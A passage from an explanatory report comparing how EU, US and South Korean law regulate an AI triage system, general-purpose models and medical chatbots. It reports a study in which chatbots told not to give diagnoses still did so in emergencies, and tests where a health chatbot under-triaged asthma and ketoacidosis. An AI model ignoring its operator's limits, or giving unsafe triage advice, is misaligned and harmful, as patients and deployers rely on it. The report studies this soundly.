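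Both laws let the company collect its evidence before it sells the triage system. Article 60 of the AI Act lets providers test Annex III systems, including this one, in real-world conditions before sale, and a test that follows its rules doesn't count as putting the system into service. Article 60 limits a test to six months, with one possible extension of six more. Device law similarly allows an unmarked device in a clinical investigation. The objection that the company could never start had more force for a cancer-detection tool, which isn't in Annex III and so fell outside Article 60 as first adopted.

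In November 2025 the European Banking Authority, which coordinates the EU's bank supervisors, published a comparison of the AI Act with banking and payments law. It found no significant contradictions, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI regulation in financial services*. The law firm adds that this doesn't mean the two sets of rules fit together seamlessly, and that a bank can't assume that obeying one means obeying the other.

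The result for banks doesn't transfer directly to hospitals, because the legislators did more to fit the AI Act to banking. Article 17(4), for example, lets a bank meet most of the quality management duty by following existing rules on its internal governance. No comparable rule treats a device maker's existing quality system as sufficient. Even so, N26, a German online bank, told Hacker and colleagues that the AI Act's conformity assessment overlapped "more or less 90%" with a section of the German supervisory rules. This is one company's estimate, and it concerns repetition rather than contradiction.

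Device makers and some of their assessors disagree about how much the duties repeat one another. Doreen Soeder, head of compliance at the medical software company Tiplu, told the same researchers that human oversight was the only new element. By this account, device law already implied much of what the AI Act makes explicit about data quality and bias. TÜV AI.Lab's *KI in sektoraler Regulierung* (2026), from a venture of German testing companies, examines whether and how far sector laws contain AI-specific requirements, and stresses how strongly AI depends on the quality of its training, validation and test data. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since manufacturers pay for the assessments that testing companies sell.

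### What compliance costs

Nobody can yet measure the full cost of following device law and the AI Act together, because the high-risk duties haven't started, so the existing figures are forecasts. In its 2021 proposal for the Act, the Commission estimated that the requirements would cost a supplier about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. A supporting study by consultants and the think tank CEPS estimated that setting up a quality management system from scratch would cost €193,000 to €330,000, with about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

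The second forecast is much higher because it assumes a firm with no quality system. A device maker already has one and would pay only for the additions. Both forecasts cover the Act as proposed in 2021, before legislators added the rules on general-purpose models, and neither includes the cost of waiting for a notified body.

The best recent evidence on delays comes from 15 interviews that Hacker and colleagues held in September and October 2025, alongside a workshop with 15 participants. Soeder reported that Tiplu's management feared further delays to a device still in development. Julia Hoxha, chief executive of Zana Technologies, described notified bodies as overworked and warned that separate reviews under the two laws would make them examine the same device twice. The single assessment under Article 43(3) is meant to prevent this duplication, so the delay depends on whether enough notified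 bodies obtain the extra authorisation in time.

Interviews like these can show what kinds of problems companies expect, but not how common or expensive they are. The researchers chose participants for their variety, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the study. Some of the interviewees' statements also need checking. Two said the AI Act was about a thousand pages long, but the version in the EU's Official Journal has 144.

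Manufacturers lobby mainly against repetition. In its position paper *AI Omnibus and MDR Revision* (2026), BVMed, a German association of device makers, asks legislators to give device law priority and avoid "duplicative horizontal obligations". Duplication would burden small firms most, because they can't spread the cost of a compliance officer over many products. acatech, Germany's national academy of engineering, reports that small and medium-sized firms make up 93% of the country's medical technology industry.

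The same academy cites a 2021 comparison that counted 222 approved medical devices with AI in the United States and 240 in Europe. These counts predate the AI Act, so they can only serve as a baseline for measuring any later delay.

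## Where do gaps remain despite the number of rules?

An AI system can fall under many rules and still have a dangerous fault that nobody is obliged to look for. This can happen because of what its maker declares, how legislators worded a definition, which part of the product a regulator examines, or what one authority assumes about another's work.

### Medical advice from a product with no medical purpose

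Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its declared purpose, so a general chatbot can tell a patient to put off seeing a doctor without counting as one. The AI Act may apply to its model and the GDPR to its chats, but neither law requires anyone to find out how often the chatbot misses a heart attack.

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions can stop a chatbot from acting like a medical device. They told 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 that they were decision support tools without authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, and so should not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, above all in emergencies. The researchers based these conditions on FDA guidance about which decision support software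 falls outside device regulation.

For each of five specialties, researchers asked GPT-4 and Llama-3 about preventive care, then about an emergency such as a stroke or an opioid overdose, and then pleaded for help as an intern who didn't know what to do. They repeated the requests five times, so each model gave 25 answers to each kind of request. The final answers on preventive care all kept to the conditions. In the emergencies, all 25 of GPT-4's answers and 13 of Llama-3's contained a specific diagnosis or treatment. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change the overall rates.

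This is good evidence that such instructions don't reliably keep a model in a non-medical role, although the two models are old and the FDA has since revised its guidance. It is weaker evidence about the quality of the advice. The researchers judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, but their table lists aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose. Aspirin doesn't treat an opioid overdose and can make a bleeding stroke worse.

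In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer product designed partly to recommend how urgently users should see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reports a test done within weeks of the launch. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions, and the researchers ran each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and whether relatives played down the symptoms. The researchers compared the 960 answers with triage levels that three physicians had set using clinical guidelines.

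In 33 of 64 answers about clear emergencies, the product recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. The answers covered only two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the product made no such error in 128 answers. Pooling the two sets lowers the error rate from 52% to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. The product handled textbook emergencies well and failed where the danger lay in how the illness was likely to develop, and this pattern is more informative than either percentage.

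The researchers also found a fault in the banner that offers a suicide helpline. The banner appeared in all 16 answers to a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, but in none when the researchers added normal blood results to the same story.

Other chatbots make similar errors. *Large language models for late-life depression* found that the recommended care was not urgent enough in 10% of answers from ChatGPT, 16% from Gemini and 22% from the Chinese chatbot Doubao. For tools built for triage in primary care, the studies in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* report rates of such errors from 2% to 17%. The cases and definitions differ, so these figures don't show that chatbots are worse than purpose-built tools. But the maker of the triage system must show evidence of its accuracy before the first sale, whereas the figures for ChatGPT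 Health came from outside researchers after its launch. OpenAI says that 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to DHInsights.

A disclaimer doesn't always keep a product outside device law. In the EU, a company would struggle to deny a medical purpose if it advertised its product as advising people how urgently they need care. Martin and Peile (2026) make a similar argument to the FDA, calling ChatGPT Health an unregulated medical device. The argument doesn't work against an ordinary chatbot whose maker never mentions medicine. The AI Act places duties on a hospital that turns a chatbot into a triage tool, but those duties don't help a patient who asks a chatbot at home.

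Britain's device regulator, the MHRA, also applies a test of intended purpose and held a workshop on the subject in February 2026. According to its *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, which isn't official policy, participants thought simple disclaimers were not enough and wanted a product's status to depend on its actual functions and risks. They also worried that a regulated product with strict limits would lose users to general chatbots without such limits, so they recommended that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice.

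That would remove good advice along with the bad. Many of the emergency suggestions in the 2025 experiment were things any bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an opioid overdose. In an interview with Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Weissman suggested that regulators could treat tools for clinicians and tools for bystanders differently.

In September 2026, an independent British commission published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* (2026). It recommended updating the definition of a medical device to make clearer when AI products count, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026), but still has to turn them into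 rules. Later that month, MHRA and FDA officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to generative AI, according to RAPS.

### A protein model outside the definition

The AI Act's heaviest duties on models apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk, so a model that isn't general-purpose is exempt from them, however dangerous it is. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, argue that ESM3, a family of models for designing and analysing proteins, falls outside these duties for this reason. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. The company EvolutionaryScale offers the two larger versions only through its own service, which filters requests for safety.

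The researchers divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent. They judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They therefore want its provider to be obliged to assess and reduce such risks, as Article 55 requires for models with systemic risk.

It is unclear whether ESM3 is a general-purpose model, because the Act requires "significant generality" without defining it. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters as general if developers trained them on large amounts of data by self-supervision (learning from the data without human labels). The language condition in the Commission's 2025 guidelines supports excluding it, because ESM3 generates proteins. The guidelines also list models of physical systems among those that fall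 outside the general-purpose category.

Annex XIII, which lists what the Commission should consider when deciding whether a model carries systemic risk, mentions biological sequences as a type of input and output. The researchers take this as a sign that legislators had biological risks in mind. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators could have been thinking of a language model that also handles DNA.

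The legal argument is otherwise sound, but covering ESM3 faces further obstacles. Article 3(64) defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, a test that is awkward to apply to a model that only handles proteins. Article 2(6) also exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, although ESM3's commercial licences make that exemption hard to claim.

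One of the paper's numbers looks wrong, and this affects the remedies. The paper gives the smallest version's training compute as 1.07 × 10^24 operations, about ten times the 10^23 in the Commission's guidelines. Training compute is commonly estimated at six operations per parameter per token (unit of training data). The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters and the paper reports 771 billion tokens, so one pass through the data would take about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, and the stated total would require 165 passes. The largest version, with 98 billion parameters, would reach that total in only two or three passes.

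The figure therefore almost certainly belongs to the largest version, and the downloadable version probably falls below 10^23. One proposed remedy is for the Commission to drop the language condition from its guidelines. If the Commission kept the compute criterion, the guidelines would then cover the largest version, which is already behind a filter, but probably not the version that anyone can download.

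The researchers also suggest that the Commission designate ESM3 directly under Article 51(1)(b), that legislators amend the Act so that models that aren't general-purpose can be designated, or that the EU add such models to its export control list. Amending the Act would take longest but is the most secure route, because Article 51 currently covers only general-purpose models. None of these steps would recall copies people have already downloaded.

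The paper's argument about danger is weaker than its argument about law. The researchers rated the seven steps using their own judgement, and they acknowledge that their model simplifies the difficulty of getting materials and a laboratory. They also cite others who think current biological tools are unlikely to add much real-world risk. So the paper gives a good reason to close the gap before a more capable protein model appears, but it doesn't establish that ESM3 itself is dangerous.

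Definitions also leave out some software much closer to the triage system. Hospitals that make devices for their own use don't need a notified body if they meet the conditions in Article 5(5) of the Medical Devices Regulation. MDCG concludes in answer 35 that such devices aren't high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act. If the hospital group built its own scan-reading tool on a downloaded model and met those conditions, no outside body would have to assess it before use. A home-made triage tool, however, would still be high-risk under Annex III. MDCG acknowledges that in-house devices carry risks and promises further guidance.

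### A fault between the model and the system

The company makes both the triage system and its model, but the two assessments concern different dangers. Companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose models must always assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other systemic risks. The notified body examines whether one device works as its maker claims for its intended patients.

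Suppose the model misunderstands an expression that many older people use for chest pain. This fault is not one of the four risks in the code, and it is arguable whether it counts as another systemic risk. Recital 110 mentions disruptions of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, and the definition in Article 3(65) covers harm that can spread at scale through products built on a model. But the definition also requires the risk to be specific to the model's high-impact capabilities, and misunderstanding a patient is a lack of capability. A model provider that left this fault out of its risk assessment would have a reasonable defence.

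The notified body could find the fault if the company's test data included enough calls from older people. But device law calls for a manufacturer to define, estimate and reduce the risks of a specific use, and a general model can do many things that nobody listed. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* presents this as a conflict between the models' general capabilities and the established approach to managing device risks.

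An assessor of one device also has little reason to ask what else runs on the same model. MDCG's 36 answers don't mention general-purpose models. The duty to watch for interactions with other AI systems doesn't solve this, because two triage products in different cities can share a model without interacting. Answer 21, on traceability, covers how devices move through the supply chain and the logs of how each one works, but neither would show an authority which devices share a model.

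In this example, with invented numbers, forty device makers build triage software on the same rented model. Each maker supplies three hospitals, and each hospital sees ten heart attacks a week. The makers tested their products on clinicians' records, which rarely contain the expression older patients use, and expect the software to miss 2% of heart attacks. On real calls it misses 5%.

| Heart attacks missed in four weeks | Expected | Actual |
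|---|---|---|
| One hospital | 0.8 | 2 |
| One device maker's three hospitals | 2.4 | 6 |
| All 120 hospitals | 96 | 240 |

A hospital with two missed heart attacks has no reason to suspect the software, and a device maker that knows of six might attribute them to chance. The fault is obvious only in the combined figures for all 120 hospitals, which no single body is sure to have. Device makers report to national authorities and the model's developer reports to the AI Office, but the developer may not learn of a death unless a device maker tells it.

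The developer is best placed to collect the figures, and some rules already support that role. Article 53 of the AI Act requires it to inform the companies that build on its model about the model's capabilities and limitations, and the code encourages it to give them a channel for reporting incidents. But these rules don't oblige device makers to report every missed heart attack to the developer, and a hospital may not recognise a miss until days later.

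### When each authority relies on another's check

Gaps can remain when each party assumes, quite naturally, that another has checked the system. The notified body may infer that the model is sound because the company reports to the AI Office. The AI Office may treat the device certificate as proof that specialists have dealt with the medical risks, and the hospital group may assume that the CE marking covers both the model and the medical risks. But the AI Office doesn't routinely look for missed heart attacks, and under the sampling rules for class IIb, the notified body may never have opened the triage system's file.

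The AI Act can't yet have produced a documented case of misplaced reliance on others' checks of high-risk systems, because its duties for those systems haven't started. An American case with an older kind of AI comes close. Hospitals across the country used a model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, to warn them of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against about 38,000 hospital stays and found that it had missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, a much worse result than Epic's own figures suggested. Nobody recorded what each hospital believed others had checked, so the case isn't clear proof of misplaced reliance, but it does show how far a model can spread before independent researchers test it thoroughly.

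Product labels can lead to the same mistake. According to HTN, the British commission found that many AI products enter the market as class I devices, which their makers certify themselves, and that people therefore know little about their risks and benefits. A hospital manager who reads "registered medical device" may well assume that someone outside the company has tested the software.

The commission's answer is to share responsibility among manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI programme, makes the related point that hospitals need to ask both whether a model is safe and whether their own staff are using it safely for the purpose at hand. Both ideas are sensible, but sharing responsibility can make this problem worse if nobody writes down who does which check. For instance, the company, the notified body and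 the hospital group could each believe that another had tested the triage system on calls from older people.

### What other laws and contracts cover

Someone who thinks these gaps are exaggerated can point to laws that apply however a system is classified. The General Product Safety Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2023/988, helps most with chatbots. It requires consumer products to be safe under reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, whatever purpose the maker declares, and a maker can easily foresee that people will ask a chatbot about chest pain. Recital 166 of the AI Act describes the regulation as a safety net for product-related AI systems that aren't high-risk.

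The regulation doesn't require outside approval before sale, and it is less clear how it applies to software that comes without a physical product. It also covers only products that consumers are likely to use, so it offers little protection against harm from a protein model or a fault in hospital software.

Under the new Product Liability Directive, courts also consider foreseeable use when deciding whether a product is defective, so a disclaimer won't automatically protect a chatbot's maker. Liability is less effective when forty companies share a faulty model, because a bereaved family sees only one death and has to connect it to the software, although courts can ease the burden of proof in technically complex cases. In a case over ESM3, the directive's exemption for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity could apply, and the claimant would in any case have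 to show that a defect in the model had caused the attack.

Contracts work best between device makers and model developers, because the AI Act will require a written agreement between them. Device makers could insist that the developer tell them about every serious fault its other customers find. A small firm might not have the bargaining power to get this term, but a large hospital group could make it a condition of buying any triage product. The British commission also wants contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers to set out each side's risk controls. Such a contract would let the hospital group see, before it signs, that neither side has agreed to test the software on the group's patients' calls.

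## How do the United States and South Korea treat the same system?

Suppose the company also sells the triage system to a hospital group in New York State. No American statute lists the product laws it joins and sets out how they combine, as the AI Act does. Congress and the states wrote each law for its own subject, and a company normally has to obey all of them. In *POM Wonderful v. Coca-Cola* (2014), for example, the Supreme Court let a juice maker sue a rival under false advertising law over a label that food law also regulated, because the two statutes complement each other. The American starting point is therefore close to the EU's cumulative application, but with far fewer rules on how to merge the compliance work.

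### When decision support counts as a device

American device law, like the EU's, starts from what the maker intends. Software is a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress took some software for clinicians out of that definition, provided that it meets four criteria:

- It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
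- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health care professional's decisions or makes recommendations to one.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that nobody has to rely primarily on the software.

The FDA (2026) explains how it applies these criteria in guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Some critics had complained that the 2022 version added conditions the statute didn't contain, according to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The new version is more lenient towards software that offers a single answer. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency won't enforce the device rules.

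This doesn't help the triage system. The FDA doesn't accept that software for a critical, time-sensitive decision can meet the fourth criterion, because a nurse with a full waiting room can't stop to check why the software put one patient first. The software it still counts as a device includes alerts for stroke or sepsis and an algorithm that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient. Urgency alone can change how the FDA treats a product. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain is treated leniently, but the same software for back pain after an accident is not.

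The ranking of emergency calls may fail the third criterion as well. The FDA counts people as professionals only if they are licensed, registered or certified to provide health care, and many call-takers are not. If the system analyzed the sound of a caller's breathing instead of the transcript, it would probably fail the first criterion too.

The exemption makes more difference to less urgent software. A tool that suggests follow-up tests for patients with chronic lung disease would need a notified body in the EU, because it informs treatment decisions. In the United States it can fall outside device law, and there is no general AI statute to cover it instead, as Annex III can in the EU. It is doubtful, though, that a language model could meet the fourth criterion. The FDA recommends describing the method, data and validation results in plain language, and a model's own account of its reasoning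 may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Because the triage system is a device, the company needs the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA reviews applications itself instead of leaving them to notified bodies. A maker can show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market (510(k) clearance), ask the FDA to classify a new kind of moderate-risk device (the De Novo route), or seek premarket approval, which is for the riskiest devices. The triage system would probably take one of the first two routes.

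These routes predate generative AI, and in August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use the technology. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious an error would be. The triage system acts with moderate independence, since a nurse decides, but its errors can kill patients. Vaidya's *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (2026) reports that provider groups want the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety of such devices. The FDA's current rules bind the device's maker, which has to control its suppliers by contract. A separate device maker renting a model would have no equivalent of Article 25(4) of the AI Act to make the developer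 cooperate.

### Security patches and change plans

Since 2023, device law has had its own cybersecurity requirements for devices with software that can connect to the internet and that attackers could exploit. The company's application must include a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale and a list of the software components, including open-source ones. The company must also have processes for issuing patches, and must fix critical vulnerabilities as soon as possible, outside its regular update cycle.

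The EU's Cyber Resilience Act imposes similar duties but excludes medical devices, so the American device rules are more explicit on this point. The FDA doesn't normally require a new clearance for a change that only strengthens security, but the fix for the queue-jumping sentence from the earlier example could require one.

The American counterpart of the EU's pre-approved change plan is the predetermined change control plan, which the FDA authorises along with the device. The company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them, and their benefits and risks. A plan might cover retraining on new records within fixed limits on accuracy. It probably couldn't cover replacing the whole model with one that has not yet been trained, because the FDA expects the changes to be specific enough to test.

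### State laws on the model

Congress has passed no statute on the safety of general-purpose models, so the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. That is ten times the EU's threshold. If the company used 3 × 10^25 operations, the EU would presume that its model carries systemic risk, but neither state law would cover it.

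Suppose instead that it used 2 × 10^26. The company must then publish a report on each new model before or at release. If its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, it must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York allows 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) identifies as one of the main differences. The time runs from the developer's determination that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's memo quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), so a developer that is slow to decide has longer to report. The report is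 short, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists its contents as the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model.

Neither law would require a report of the patient who died in the waiting room, because the death wasn't a critical incident. Critical incidents involve tampering with or theft of the model, loss of control over it, deception of its developer, or harm from a catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon, could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Even the 240 missed heart attacks in the earlier example wouldn't qualify, because a model's mistakes about patients don't fall into any of these categories. A company that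 has signed the EU's code of practice would have to report a single death involving its model.

The new office in New York's financial regulator can accept federal laws or guidance as alternative standards for incident reporting, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California in regulating development of frontier AI models*. This resembles the EU's deemed compliance. FDA device reports would be a poor candidate because they concern injured patients, not the incidents New York wants reported.

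Federal device law can displace state law, because states may not impose safety requirements on a device that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that this bars most ordinary injury claims over devices with full premarket approval. In 1996 it had allowed such claims over a device with 510(k) clearance. So whether the patient's family could sue the company under state law might depend on which route the company had taken through the FDA. Federal device law is unlikely to bar SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because they regulate the model whatever product it goes into.

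### Health records and critical infrastructure

Coverage under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, depends on who holds the data. The law covers most health care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle patient information for them. That includes the hospital group, and also the company if it processes patient records for the group. HIPAA doesn't normally cover the maker of a chatbot that receives the same symptoms directly from a patient at home, whereas the GDPR covers both situations.

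After a breach, the group must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must tell the Department of Health and Human Services in the same period if the breach affects 500 people or more, and can report smaller breaches annually. The company also has up to 60 days to tell the group, but their contract will usually set a much shorter limit.

Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the department cut the time for answering a patient's request for records from 30 days to 15, and that hospitals must comply by 19 July 2027. Patients can request records that a hospital uses to make decisions about them, so the group should be ready to hand over stored triage rankings.

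The US counterpart of NIS2's reporting duty is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. It does not yet bind the hospital group. Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, reports that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) missed an October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and that the White House was still reviewing it on 10 November 2026. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Covered organisations will then have to report an incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

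CISA's 2024 proposal would cover hospitals with at least 100 beds and makers of class II and III medical devices. CIRCIA could therefore cover the company as a device maker, as NIS2 probably does. CISA may narrow these categories. According to *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, the agency hasn't published the draft final rule, and many organisations have asked it to align the new duty with existing ones. CIRCIA exempts an organisation from reporting if it must report substantially similar information to another federal agency in a similar time and the two agencies have agreed to share it. A HIPAA notice is unlikely to be enough, because HIPAA allows 60 days and CIRCIA allows 72 hours.

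| Law | Trigger | Who bears the duties | Reporting deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device law | Medical purpose, outside the decision support exemption | Company; hospital group for reports of deaths and serious injuries | Company: 30 days, or 5 working days if urgent action is needed; group: 10 working days | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Model above 10^26 operations | Model developer | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | In force |
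| RAISE Act (New York) | Model above 10^26 operations | Model developer | 72 hours | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| HIPAA | Provider, insurer or contractor handling patient data | Hospital group and company | Without unreasonable delay, at most 60 days | In force |
| CIRCIA | Being a covered infrastructure organisation | Hospital group, and probably the company | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | Final rule awaits approval |

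Suppose the faulty update from the earlier example had reached the New York hospitals under these rules. The company learned on Tuesday that the software had ranked patients with chest pain too low. It must report to the FDA by the following Tuesday if restoring the old version was necessary to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm, and within 30 days otherwise. When a doctor links the death to the ranking on Friday, the hospital group has ten working days to report it to both the FDA and the company. EU device law puts no such duty on hospitals. The notices about the leaked summaries can take up to 60 days.

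The earliest fixed deadline is therefore a week after the update, whereas in the EU the group would have had to send its first warning within 24 hours. CIRCIA may not change this much even when it applies, because it covers events that compromise systems without lawful authority, and the company's own engineers released the update. More importantly, no one would have to report the fault to an American authority as a fault in the model. The FDA would find out whether other products share the fault only if their makers also filed reports.

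### The primary mode of action

The FDA has long dealt with products that fall under two sets of rules. It reviews drugs, biological products and devices in separate centres, each with its own procedures. A drug-eluting stent is both a device and a drug, because it is a mesh tube that holds an artery open and releases a medicine to stop it from narrowing again. In 1990 Congress told the agency to assign each of these combination products to a lead centre based on the product's "primary mode of action".

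The FDA defines a product's primary mode of action as the one expected to contribute most to its overall therapeutic effect. A drug-coated stent works mainly by holding the artery open, so the device centre leads and consults the drug centre. A syringe prefilled with a drug goes to the drug centre. If neither action clearly dominates, the FDA chooses the centre that already handles similar products or, if there is none, the one with the most expertise in the main safety questions. A maker can request a formal decision, and if the FDA doesn't answer within 60 days, the maker's own proposal stands.

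The lead centre usually handles a single application, but the maker still has to meet the manufacturing requirements for drugs as well as devices. It can use one quality system to meet both sets.

Makers have fought over the assignment because a lot of money depends on it. In the 2025 fiscal year, the FDA's fee for an application with clinical data was about $4.3 million for a new drug and $541,000 for premarket approval of a device. Drugs also tend to need larger trials. Prevor, a French company, sold a liquid for washing chemical splashes off skin and argued that it worked mainly by rinsing. The FDA treated it as a drug-led product because the liquid also neutralised the chemicals. A federal court rejected the agency's reasoning in 2012, and again in 2014 after the FDA had reworded its test.

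A product with only one part can also meet both the drug and device definitions. Genus Medical Technologies made a barium liquid that patients swallow before an X-ray. The FDA accepted that the liquid might meet the device definition but regulated it as a drug, claiming that it could choose. In 2021 an appeals court disagreed and held that a product meeting the narrower device definition must be regulated as a device. Even after three decades of practice, the classification was settled only in 2022, when Congress passed a law that made such liquids drugs.

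The method could determine which authority leads on some AI products. If one program both ranked patients and chose ambulance routes, the authority responsible for its most important function could lead. The EU could have used a similar test to decide who supervises the triage system under the AI Act, but it relies on a list of exceptions instead.

This approach works much less well for the model. The test compares contributions to a product's benefit, and the danger that a model might help someone build a weapon contributes nothing to treating patients. The device authority would always lead for the triage system, and the weapons risk would never affect the result. The FDA's centres also share a statute, a commissioner and an aim, so the lead centre can routinely consult the others. The FDA and California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, share none of these.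 The procedure is the part most worth copying, because a company that doesn't know which authority leads can get an answer within 60 days.

### What the federal bills would change

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals before Congress, none of which has become law. The FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

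FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE differ in how closely the government would examine a model. FRONTIER has no binding federal safety standards and would rely on independent organisations to do the checking. MONITOR would also rely on independent organisations, but it would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. SAFE would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, including deployment for internal use. Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, but the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model.

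None of the provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe would take powers away from the FDA or exempt medical devices. American courts are reluctant to find that a new statute has silently repealed an old one, so the company would need the FDA's permission for the triage system and would also have to satisfy the Commerce Department about the model. If the department halted a model already in use, hospitals could lose their triage software unless the order made an exception for them. Detailed rules for such cases would be more useful than another general duty to coordinate.

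The three proposals also leave stronger state laws in place, so the company could have to report one incident to Commerce, California and New York. This is a recent change in approach. A June 2026 draft, the Great American AI Act, would have suspended state laws on the development of AI models for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* describes a federal policy framework that preferred existing sector regulators to a new AI regulator. Under that framework, the FDA would have been the main federal authority for the triage system, and no particular regulator would have been responsible for the model.

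### South Korea's AI Basic Act

Like the EU, South Korea chose a general AI law, but a much lighter one, and it gave device law a larger role. The AI Basic Act and its enforcement decree, the government regulation that fills in the details, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*.

High-impact AI, the nearest Korean equivalent of the EU's high-risk class, means a system that is used in a listed area and can seriously affect or endanger life, physical safety or fundamental rights. In the translation by Pháp luật và Phát triển, a Vietnamese law journal, the listed areas include energy, drinking water, health care services and medical devices. The triage system qualifies under both health care services and medical devices, and the grid variant would qualify under energy. Korea therefore puts hospitals and power grids in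 one list, while the EU has separate routes for products and uses.

The maker must determine for itself whether its system is high-impact. According to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, a guideline gives criteria and examples for each sector, and a company in doubt can ask the science ministry, which can consult an expert committee, for confirmation. Companies with high-impact AI must manage its risks, be able to explain its results as far as technically feasible, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep documents that show what they did.

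These duties fall on businesses that develop AI or that offer products and services built on it. The law firm Shin & Kim describes both types, and the Korean word usually translated as "deployer" refers to the second. A device maker that rents a model from another company would be a deployer in this sense. A hospital group that only buys the triage system is more likely to be a user, with no comparable duties, though one could argue that it offers a medical service built on AI. In the EU, the group is clearly a deployer.

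Under the AI Basic Act's deemed-compliance rule, a company counts as having met the duties for high-impact AI if it has taken equivalent measures under another law, as the decree specifies. When the government drafted the decree, it consulted the ministries responsible for medicines, finance, nuclear safety and other sectors, and gave the Digital Medical Products Act, which has governed software-based medical devices since January 2025, as an example of such a law. A company that meets that law's requirements for the triage system can therefore use the same work to satisfy the AI Basic Act.

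The EU has no such rule in force for medical devices, so the Korean approach is much cheaper for the company. But it protects patients only to the extent that the two laws require the same checks. If the device reviewers check accuracy but not whether the ranking disadvantages older patients, a generous reading of "equivalent" would remove the only other duty to check for such a disadvantage.

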